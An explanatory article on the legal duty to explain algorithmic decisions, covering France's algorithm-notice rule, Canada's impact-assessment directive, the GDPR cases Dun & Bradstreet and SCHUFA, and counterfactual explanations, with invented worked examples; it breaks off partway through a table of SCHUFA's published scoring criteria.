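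France has required written reasons of law and fact for most unfavourable decisions since 1979. In Canada, the Supreme Court held in *Vavilov* (2019) that a decision must rest on a coherent chain of reasoning that the facts and the law justify. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on the equivalent duty in EU law, says the duty is meant to enable people to challenge decisions and courts to review them. It finds that the duty is a useful starting point when officials rely on AI but leaves several matters unclear.

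Nadia, an invented claimant in France, receives housing aid under an invented formula that pays €300 a month minus 20 per cent of household income above €1,000. She earns €1,200 a month, so she gets 300 − 0.2 × 200 = €260. The benefits office then concludes that a partner who earns €800 a month has been living with her for six months. With a household income of €2,000, she should have received 300 − 0.2 × 1,000 = €100 a month, so the office demands 6 × €160 = €960 back.

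A notice like the ones American lenders send would list "household income" and "household composition". Both factors are accurate, but Nadia says the man is her lodger. To argue this, she needs to know which provision counts a partner's income, what evidence the office has about the two of them, and why it thinks this evidence meets the legal definition of a couple. Even an accurate ranking of the program's factors would include none of this.

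### The four items

France's Law for a Digital Republic of 2016 added a duty specific to algorithms. An authority that uses algorithmic processing as a basis for a decision about an individual must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also give them the rules and main features of the processing. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) recount in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* that the Senate added the notice requirement to the original bill against the government's wishes, because a right to ask would remain "virtual" if people didn't know an algorithm had been used.

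A decree in France's official gazette, the Journal officiel (2017), lists the four things that the authority must supply in an intelligible form on request.

| Item in the decree | What Nadia would receive |
|---|---|
| How far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision | A program recalculated her aid and drafted the demand, and an official approved it |
| The data and their sources | Her income from the tax authority, the man's income from his employer, and his moving-in date from an inspector's report |
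| The parameters and any weights, as applied to her situation | The €1,000 threshold and the 20 per cent rate, applied to €2,000 a month |
| The operations that the processing performed | The new monthly amount, its subtraction from €260, and the multiplication by six |

Nadia can now redo the calculation and, if the man moved in only three months ago, show that she owes at most €480. Because the office discloses the whole calculation, it doesn't have to rank the factors, so it also avoids the lender's problem of choosing a baseline.

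The four items still don't amount to reasons. Nadia would learn from them that the program had "partner: yes" on file and where the entry came from, but not why a man who pays rent counts as a partner. To learn that, she would need the ordinary statement of law and fact, which the authority must give her without being asked.

The list works well for taxes and benefits, where a statute sets the formula, but badly for a neural network, whose weights would mean nothing to a claimant. The information must be in an intelligible form, which presumably rules out handing over the weights, but the decree doesn't specify what to provide instead, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation.

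An authority may withhold information that the law protects as secret. Larger bodies, broadly those with more than 50 staff, must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online. According to Etalab (2020), the government's open-data office, fully automated decisions without the notice have been void since 1 July 2020. The French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), notes that data-protection law can also apply to the same decision.

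### Systems that revise their own rules

In 2018 a new French data-protection act gave public authorities more freedom to make fully automated decisions. The act required an authority to control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm had processed her case. A group of senators referred the act to the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which rules on whether statutes comply with the constitution.

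The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) held, based on that requirement, that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation. The authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose operating principles it cannot disclose without breaching a legal secret.

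Suppose a benefits office used a model that adjusted its own weights every night. The office might refuse a claim on Tuesday that it would have granted on Wednesday, and no official would have approved either set of weights. The ruling forbids this, but an office can still use machine learning by training a model on old cases, approving the result and keeping it fixed until it approves a new version.

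A fixed model can still be opaque, however. A neural network that nobody has altered since its approval would pass the test on self-revision, but the office would struggle to explain it to a claimant in detail, as the act separately requires. The ruling also covers only decisions made without human involvement. An authority can avoid both prohibitions by having an official make the final decision, and the official may contribute little.

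### The exception for Parcoursup

Parcoursup is the national website through which people apply for undergraduate courses in France. Committees at each institution examine the applications and may use software to sort them, for example by a weighted average of school marks. The 2018 act that introduced the procedure exempted institutions from the four-item rule and from the duty to publish their algorithms, with the stated aim of protecting the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. An applicant may instead ask for the criteria and methods used to assess her application, and for the "pedagogical reasons" behind the decision.

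The student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for its local algorithms and their source code. The university never replied, which under French law counts as a refusal. The dispute reached the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, which referred the constitutional question.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the exemption on one condition. It derived a right of access to administrative documents from the Declaration of 1789, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. Legislators may limit this right for a reason of general interest if the limit is proportionate. The Conseil accepted the secrecy of deliberation as such a reason, because a committee that settles its criteria has already begun to judge the applications.

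It gave three more reasons for finding the limit proportionate. An institution may not decide on an application by algorithm alone. Applicants can read in advance what knowledge and skills each course expects, along with the general criteria. After a refusal, they can learn how the institution ranked and weighted its criteria, possibly including those in its software.

The condition concerns third parties. The Council considered it disproportionate to keep the criteria from them once the admissions season was over, so each institution must publish a report on the criteria it used and, where relevant, how far it relied on algorithms. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it would help courses produce these reports.

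The argument from human judgement is the weakest part of the decision, because the Council reasoned from what the law requires of committees and not from what they do. If a committee with 5,000 applications looks closely only at those near the cut-off, a formula has settled most of the others, and there was little deliberation about them to keep secret. An applicant rejected by the formula would learn more from the four items on the decree's list than from pedagogical reasons. An applicant whose file the committee did discuss would learn more from the pedagogical reasons, because she would want to know why it found her unsuited to the course, which is closer to a justification than anything on the list.

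### What people get when they ask

In 2023, Ducros and colleagues tested the French rights of access. They chose 14 systems belonging to public bodies and companies, from metro ticket barriers to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud, and requested the information that the law entitled them to. Although they knew what to ask for, they received only six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. The sixth came from Pôle emploi, the public employment service, which disclosed the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails. The sample is small, and some requests relied on data-protection law or on the right to source code, so the result is not a compliance rate for the four-item rule.

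They then collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which an administrative court dealt with the 2016 rule. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands for repayment like Nadia's. Pierre-Henry Desfarges, a lawyer with a background in technology law, represented the claimant in 90 per cent of the cases. The courts annulled only one decision because the notice was missing, a demand for repayment of housing aid that the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise struck down in December 2022. Many other claimants won on other grounds.

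Most of these claimants suspected that they had been selected by the risk score that French family benefit offices use to choose which households to inspect. The courts usually answered that an official had made the final decision after examining the file, so the decision was not based on the algorithm and the office did not have to give notice. Ducros and colleagues object that this splits a single process in two, because the demand depended on an inspection that would not have happened without the score.

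Courts have also interpreted the rule inconsistently. Eight rulings limited it to decisions based solely on an algorithm, although the article contains no such limit. Five others, one of them from the Conseil d'État, applied it to decisions that an algorithm had determined "in whole or in part". Five courts criticised the claimant for failing to prove that an algorithm had played a role, which the notice should have told her. In 37 rulings the court added that the notice was a formality and that its absence did not make a decision unlawful.

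Parliament added to the confusion. In 2018 a Senate committee proposed an explicit rule that any decision without the required notice was void. The government adopted the idea but put the sanction in an article that covers only fully automated decisions. An authority where an official takes the final step can therefore argue that there is no sanction for omitting the notice.

French courts annul decisions that lack adequate reasons, and Ducros and colleagues suggest treating the algorithm's rules as part of those reasons. A missing notice would then be a serious defect, because it keeps the person from learning part of the grounds. Judges have not adopted this idea and regard the notice as part of the law on access to documents, where the legislature placed it. Officials apparently think the same way, since Ducros and colleagues cite fieldwork at Etalab in which administrators saw transparency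 as unconnected with the duty to give reasons.

These rulings are better evidence of how courts read the rule than of how often authorities break it. If a risk score isn't a basis for the demand, the office did nothing wrong by leaving it out. There is little evidence outside the courts, although the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the health minister in a written question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, whether the national family benefits fund was applying the rule. Researchers cannot easily collect more. When one of Ducros's co-authors asked the commission on access to administrative documents for its past opinions, the commission conceded that it had neither the software nor the staff to anonymise them.

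### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government starts from the idea that more serious decisions call for more explanation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, applies to systems that make an administrative decision about a client, or a "related assessment". Its scale of duties reflects a principle in its definition of procedural fairness, that an authority's legal obligations increase with a decision's effect on a person's rights and interests.

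Before putting a system into use, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire that the department fills in about its own project. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in all:

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
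| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

The department answers another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about how it will manage the risks, for instance through consultation, audit trails or a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

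For example, a system with 90 risk points belongs in Level III, because 90 is 53 per cent of 169. If the department also scores 62 or more for its precautions, the 90 points become 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. Systems at Levels I and II may decide alone, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The weights only loosely follow the directive's principle. The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points, or 36 per cent of the total, so a system with the maximum score on both and zero elsewhere would reach only Level II, however serious its consequences. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that doesn't know whether its system poses a certain risk gets the same score as one that has ruled the risk out.

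### The explanation owed at each level

Under the April 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department with a Level I system had to publish a general explanation of common results that described the system's role, the data, the criteria and the output. At higher levels, the department also had to send clients an explanation with any decision that refused them a benefit or service or took regulatory action against them. Clients didn't have to ask for this explanation, whereas people in France do.

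The Treasury Board amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency and stronger accountability of senior officials among the changes, without setting out the duty level by level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the preceding November, shows what officials had in mind:

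| Level | Explanation in the November 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| I | A published account of the system's role, its data and their sources, the criteria and operations it applies, its output, the principal factors behind a decision, and the results of any reviews or audits |
| II, III and IV | The same published account and, with every refusal or regulatory action, a personal explanation of the reason for the decision, the principal factors that led to the system's output, and how officials used that output |

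The Level I list resembles the French decree, but it describes the system in general rather than one person's case. The personal explanation goes further than the decree. It would have to give "the reason or justification" for the decision, and describing how officials used the output would address the problem that defeated most of the French claimants. The draft's explanation requirement is the same for Levels II, III and IV. Higher levels mainly bring more scrutiny of the system, through outside review, human involvement and approval from higher up, rather than more content in the client's letter.

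One published assessment covers a machine-learning model that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, partly by giving priority to active claims. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. The department therefore had to publish only a general explanation, and did not have to notify claimants or get an outside review. This seems reasonable for a tool that sorts files, but someone whose claim waited longer because of the sorting would receive no letter about it and would have to find the explanation on a government website without knowing to look. The November 2024 draft would have required a notice even at Level I.

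A system can receive a higher rating without having a more powerful role in the decision. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* assigned Level II to a prototype AI assistant for clearing the backlog of federal pay cases.

### Criticism of the directive

The government's third review, which led to the 2023 amendments, found that the directive lacked criteria for a "meaningful explanation". The government also judged its approach to publishing explanations unclear. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told members of parliament that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one (testimony on openparliament.ca).

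The amended text lists what an explanation has to cover, which addresses part of this criticism. It includes no method for testing whether clients understand the explanation or whether the explanation is faithful to the system. A department could accurately describe the data, the criteria and the output and still produce an explanation that a claimant cannot use.

The directive also excludes test systems and covers only decisions and assessments about clients, so a department can use AI in other ways without publishing an impact assessment. When officials compiled a first public register of federal AI systems, they used access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as impact assessments. The impact assessments alone evidently did not cover every system the government was using.

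Enforcement is largely internal. A department that ignores the directive may face measures under federal financial law, but the directive gives clients no new right of appeal. It requires the department to inform them of any remedies they already have.

### What each approach leaves to the authority

A French authority cannot choose to give a claimant the data but not the weights, or only two of the four items because the benefit is small. It does have discretion at an earlier step, when it decides whether an algorithm was a basis for the decision. If it decides that none was, it owes nothing under the rule, and the courts have mostly accepted a narrow reading of "basis". It also has some latitude over what counts as intelligible and which information is secret.

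That first question matters less in Canada, because the directive also covers assessments that only support a decision. The department uses its judgement when it fills in the questionnaire, where it estimates how serious and how reversible the system's effects are. Its answers help determine what it must later tell people. The answers are published, so outsiders can dispute them, but few clients will, and a wrong answer about the system's effects is harder to prove than a missing item on a list.

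If a risk score led to the inspection of Nadia's household, the office in France could demand its €960 without mentioning the score, on the reading most courts have adopted. Under Canada's directive, the score would probably count as a related assessment, and the office would determine its level by completing a questionnaire about itself. At Level I, Nadia could find a general description of the score online. At a higher level, the draft's wording would entitle her to be told with the demand what had raised her score and what the inspector did with it.

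## A refused phone contract in Austria: the right to an explanation under the GDPR

French and Canadian rules on algorithmic decisions apply to public authorities. The EU's GDPR also applies to private companies, and the leading case on what they must explain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract.

### The wording of the regulation

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person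 ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. European data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review" (guidelines quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

Articles 13 and 14 require a company to inform a person when it collects data from her or obtains them elsewhere, and Article 15 lets her ask for information later. Under all three, a company that makes decisions of this kind must say so, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain their significance and likely consequences for her.

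None of these articles contains the word "explanation", but Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

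Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version mentioned it only in the preamble. They also distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining one decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a company has decided anything, so they cover only the system. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests the future. On their reading, a bank would have to tell Ana which factors its model used, but not why she scored 552.

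Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. An account with too little detail for that breaks the rule. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated, because someone with a full description of a model and her own data can work out her result. This argument holds for Ana's short scorecard but is weak for a neural network. The first argument applies to any model, and the EU's highest court later reasoned in much the same way.

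France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues*.

### When a score is the decision

Credit bureaus could also avoid the duty by arguing that they only calculate scores and that the lender decides. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued this after a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

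On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank were treated as making a decision. The bank would then have to explain a formula it had never seen, while the credit bureau that knew the formula would have no duty to explain it.

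The test depends on how the bureau's customers use its score. One bank may treat the score as decisive while another gives it little weight, and the bureau may not know how each bank uses it.

### The good score and the bad one

An Austrian customer, whom the courts call CK, was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU describes what she had to do to find out why.

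CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company sued, claiming a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how the company had arrived at the score.

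The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had already done enough. CK then sued the city. The Administrative Court of Vienna now had to work out exactly what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
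- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. She could use the first four items to recalculate her own score, and the list to check whether the company had really been using that formula.

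There was good reason to check, because the information CK received, including the score, showed her to be very creditworthy, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If the Vienna court was right about this, "equal weighting" explained a number that had not determined the result, and the explanation would not have been faithful, however clearly the company had written it.

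The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice in February 2022 how much CK was entitled to know, and whether she had to be able to verify it. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025.

### A right to an explanation, in a usable form

The Court began with the word "meaningful", which varies across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the German and English that it must be intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company cannot choose the least demanding one.

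The Court held that the main purpose of giving people this information about an automated decision is to let them express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. From this it derived "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15, which is binding. For decisions covered by Article 22, this settles the dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi.

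A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. If Dun & Bradstreet gave CK one result and the phone operator another, it has to explain how it reached the second and why the two differ. This amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, although the Court did not use the term.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't plead that its model is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but press releases aren't binding.

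For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation or something close to one. The Court offered this as an option the Vienna court could accept, so companies can still explain in other ways.

The Court neither approved nor rejected the expert's list as a whole, though CK can get the data about herself under the general right of access. In *Explaining credit scores* (2025), Langenbucher and Bauer read the judgment as denying consumers the formula. They object that experts could have simplified the formula for consumers, audited it or used it in litigation. The Court said only that a formula alone is insufficient, which leaves slightly more room for disclosure than their reading suggests. But it also cited guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose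 the full algorithm, so most companies will probably refuse to disclose the formula.

### Who decides what is secret

Dun & Bradstreet had decided for itself that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that companies may not make that decision themselves. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

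Austrian law, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance like this, because the GDPR requires someone to weigh each case.

The same procedure applies to the list of other people's scores. CK may never see it, but a judge can compare it with what the company told her to check whether the explanation is true. This check helps only people who reach a court or an authority, and CK's own attempt had taken more than five years since her first victory.

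### Finding the nearest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed a way to calculate statements of the kind the Court suggested. Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the desired result. It chooses altered data x′ to solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

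Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model, y′ is the result she wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalizes missing the desired result, and the second keeps the changes small. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the model's output is close enough to y′. It needs no access to the inside of the model if it can try enough inputs and observe the outputs.

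Distance needs a common scale, since nobody can directly compare dollars with months. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide the change in each factor by that factor's typical spread among people in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, which is the median of the distances between each person's value and the median value.

Ben, the invented American applicant, scored 350 and could have reached the required 400 by changing any one of three factors. Suppose the spreads are $15,000 for income, 5 percentage points for the debt ratio and 20 months for the time since a missed payment.

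| Change that brings Ben to 400 | Size of change | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by $12,500 | 12.5 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Debt ratio down by 10 points | 10 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 25 more months without a missed payment | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |

The method picks the higher income. Incomes vary widely among these applicants, so a $12,500 change is less than one typical deviation, while a 10-point change in debt ratio is two typical deviations.

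If the three distances are not divided by the spreads, they are 12.5, 10 and 25, and the nearest change is to the debt ratio instead. But this ranking depends on the units. If the lender recorded the time since a missed payment in years, 25 months would count as about 2.1, and waiting would become the nearest change.

A third measure keeps the spreads but squares each scaled change before adding them up. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so the best solution combines about $7,700 more income, a debt ratio 1.1 points lower and 7 more months without a missed payment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell prefer to add the changes without squaring them because the resulting solution tends to alter few factors, which makes the explanation easier to read.

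None of these measures reflects how hard a change would be for Ben, who might have enough savings to pay off his debts next week.

### Objections to counterfactual explanations

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticise this approach in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that a change in a model's input may not correspond to any action a person can take. Ben might have to change jobs or move to another city to raise his income by $12,500, and the spread of incomes among other applicants isn't a measure of how hard that would be for him.

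Changes also have side effects, both in the model and in the rest of a person's life. Ben spends $12,000 a year, 30 per cent of his income, on his debts. If he earned more and his payments stayed the same, his debt ratio would fall as well, so he would reach 400 points with an income of about $47,000. The table lists the required income as $52,500 because it holds the debt ratio fixed.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan add that the advice holds only if the model stays the same. Ben could wait 25 months and find that the lender had since retrained its model or raised its cut-off. The lender would also need to know much more about his life to recommend the change that suits him best, so helpful explanations might require more intrusive data collection.

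Someone must also choose which counterfactual to send. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a scoring company could choose those that make its decisions look best, and that neither consumers nor outside observers could easily detect this without access to the model. Ben's lender might know that its record of the missed payment was unreliable, and so send him a letter that was accurate but mentioned only his income.

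A lender can send several counterfactuals and let the person choose, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves recommend. All three of Ben's would fit in a short letter. This works less well with 20 factors, because many combinations would lead to approval and the lender would again have to select a few. Engineers can also build known links into the calculation, such as the one between income and the debt ratio, and exclude impossible changes. To deal with changing models, a lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, though it would bear the risk if the economy worsened.

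To counter selective explanations, Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that could inspect the model and produce explanations in a standard form. Data protection authorities can already demand whatever information they need from a company, but producing explanations for everyone who asks would be a much larger task.

The objections about practical advice matter less when the aim is to contest a decision. If Ben reads that 25 more months would have been enough, he learns that the missed payment counted and can check its date, even if he does not intend to wait. To help him contest the decision, the company should send him the data it used along with the counterfactuals.

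Langenbucher and Bauer note that CK was subject to two automated decisions, the bureau's calculation of her score and the operator's refusal, which presumably followed from a fixed minimum score. Her case concerned only the first. A bureau that doesn't know the operator's minimum can tell her how other data would have changed her score, but not whether that change would have got her the contract.

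### How lawyers and laypeople respond to explanations

State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of the kind that software now produces, using an invented credit application to a bank with a fully automated system. The explanations included feature attributions and contrastive explanations, which describe similar applicants who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews.

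The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation helped a person exercise her rights, which the Court also identified as the purpose of an explanation. The sample is too small to represent lawyers in general. Still, if specialists in law and AI struggle with these explanations, most loan applicants probably would too.

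An explanation that people understand may make them less likely to object. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) reports their average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale. It was 5.26 among those given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

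Participants' confidence that the process was reliable also rose, from 2.82 to 4.22, when they received an explanation. The researchers attribute most of this effect on trust to participants feeling they were treated with respect.

This is awkward for the Court's reasoning that explanations are meant to help people contest decisions. Fewer appeals could be good if people drop hopeless cases, but a general description of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the particular result, even though it would be little help in finding a mistake in one's own case. The finding supports the suspicion of Wasserman Rozen and colleagues that explanations strengthen the decision-maker's authority. It does not show how people behave when an explanation reveals an error, since the three groups differed only in what they read about the AI. Participants were also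 imagining a lawsuit, with none of their own money or rights at stake.

### Enforcement since the judgment

In 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, decided a case much like CK's. A man had hired a service to find him energy contracts. In October 2023 it applied to a supplier on his behalf, and within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The authority concluded that no human could have checked the application, made the decision and written the message in that time.

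The supplier had relied on a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The bureau argued that its score was only a recommendation, that its method was a trade secret, and that the Court's 2025 judgment concerned a different situation. The supplier referred the man to the bureau's information and argued that the refusal had no significant effect because he had found another contract. The authority noted that this contract was less favourable.

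The Datenschutzbehörde found that both companies had failed to inform him properly. It found a breach of Article 22 itself only by the bureau, and forbade the bureau to score him for automated decisions of this kind without his consent. Both companies had four weeks to give him an explanation that met four conditions:

- It must disclose which of his data went into the score and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation.
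- It must make clear how much each input mattered and how it affected the result.
- It must describe how the score could affect whether he gets, keeps or loses a contract.
- An average person must be able to understand it and find it easily.

The second condition is closer to a feature attribution than to the counterfactual the Court had suggested. A company that sent only "you would have passed with one more year at your current address" would probably not meet it. The order doesn't specify a baseline for measuring how much each input mattered, so the bureau can still influence which factor appears most important.

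When the man threatened to sue over wrong or incomplete data, the bureau reviewed his score by hand and improved it, before anyone had properly explained the original score.

In a far larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and had closed accounts permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while shut out. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

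The authority announced the fine in August 2026. It was the second-largest ever under European privacy law, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

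The authority fined Uber for automating the decisions unlawfully and for telling drivers too little about the automation. It did not have to judge whether a particular explanation was good enough. The fine therefore gives companies a strong reason to add human review and to disclose that they automate decisions, but little guidance on how to answer a driver who asks why the software suspended him.

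### Changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have reworded Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a permission to make them under certain conditions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of this change from the member states' first draft.

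A later draft from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also words Article 22 as a right. But its preamble keeps another of the Commission's ideas, that a company could automate a decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it. The Austrian energy supplier had argued that it received up to 10,000 applications a month, too many for its staff to assess. Under the draft, the supplier would not need to show that human assessment was impossible.

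The draft keeps the wording of Article 15 but changes the conditions for using it. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who abused their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. That could have been a problem for someone like CK, who wanted the information because of a dispute over a phone contract. The May draft instead requires the company to show an abusive intention.

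The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations on the final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has already changed its version. Rijo reports that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Companies may now automate significant decisions that fall under none of the three exceptions, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Companies must still tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. British courts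 may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment when interpreting these duties but don't have to follow it.

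## Germany's SCHUFA score: publishing the whole formula

The Court of Justice held that a complex formula alone does not explain a credit score, but left open whether a simple one could. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the Court's 2023 judgment on scoring, has since tried a simple formula. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* reports that the bureau introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 to replace its secret ones. The score is the sum of the points for twelve criteria, which SCHUFA selected from 250 candidates, according to the trade association BIIA.

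The change affects nearly every adult in Germany. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reports that SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people and that some 11,000 companies, including banks, online shops and phone operators, can request its data.

### Twelve criteria and one person's score

Lena, an invented applicant, moved to another city three months ago after ten and a half years in the same flat. She has always paid her bills and has no debts. The table shows how many points she gets for each criterion.

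| Criterion | Published points | Lena | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 for none; 100 for a settled default, 135 a year after settlement, 152 after two years | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 under three months, 12 after one year, 23 after four, 49 after ten, 69 after 20; 18 for having none | 10½ years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 under six months, then 14, 23 after one year, 59 after five, 74 after ten, 81 after 15; 24 for having none | No card | 24 |
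| Time at current address | 0 up to seven months, then 6, rising yearly to 63 after ten years; 75 after 15, 94 after 20 | 3 months | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 under one year; 36 over two years or for having none | None | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 for none or one, 71 for two, 40 for three, 0 for four or more | Two | 71 |
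| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 for none, 0 for three or more | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 for up to three years or no loan, 0 for more than six years | No loan | 61 |
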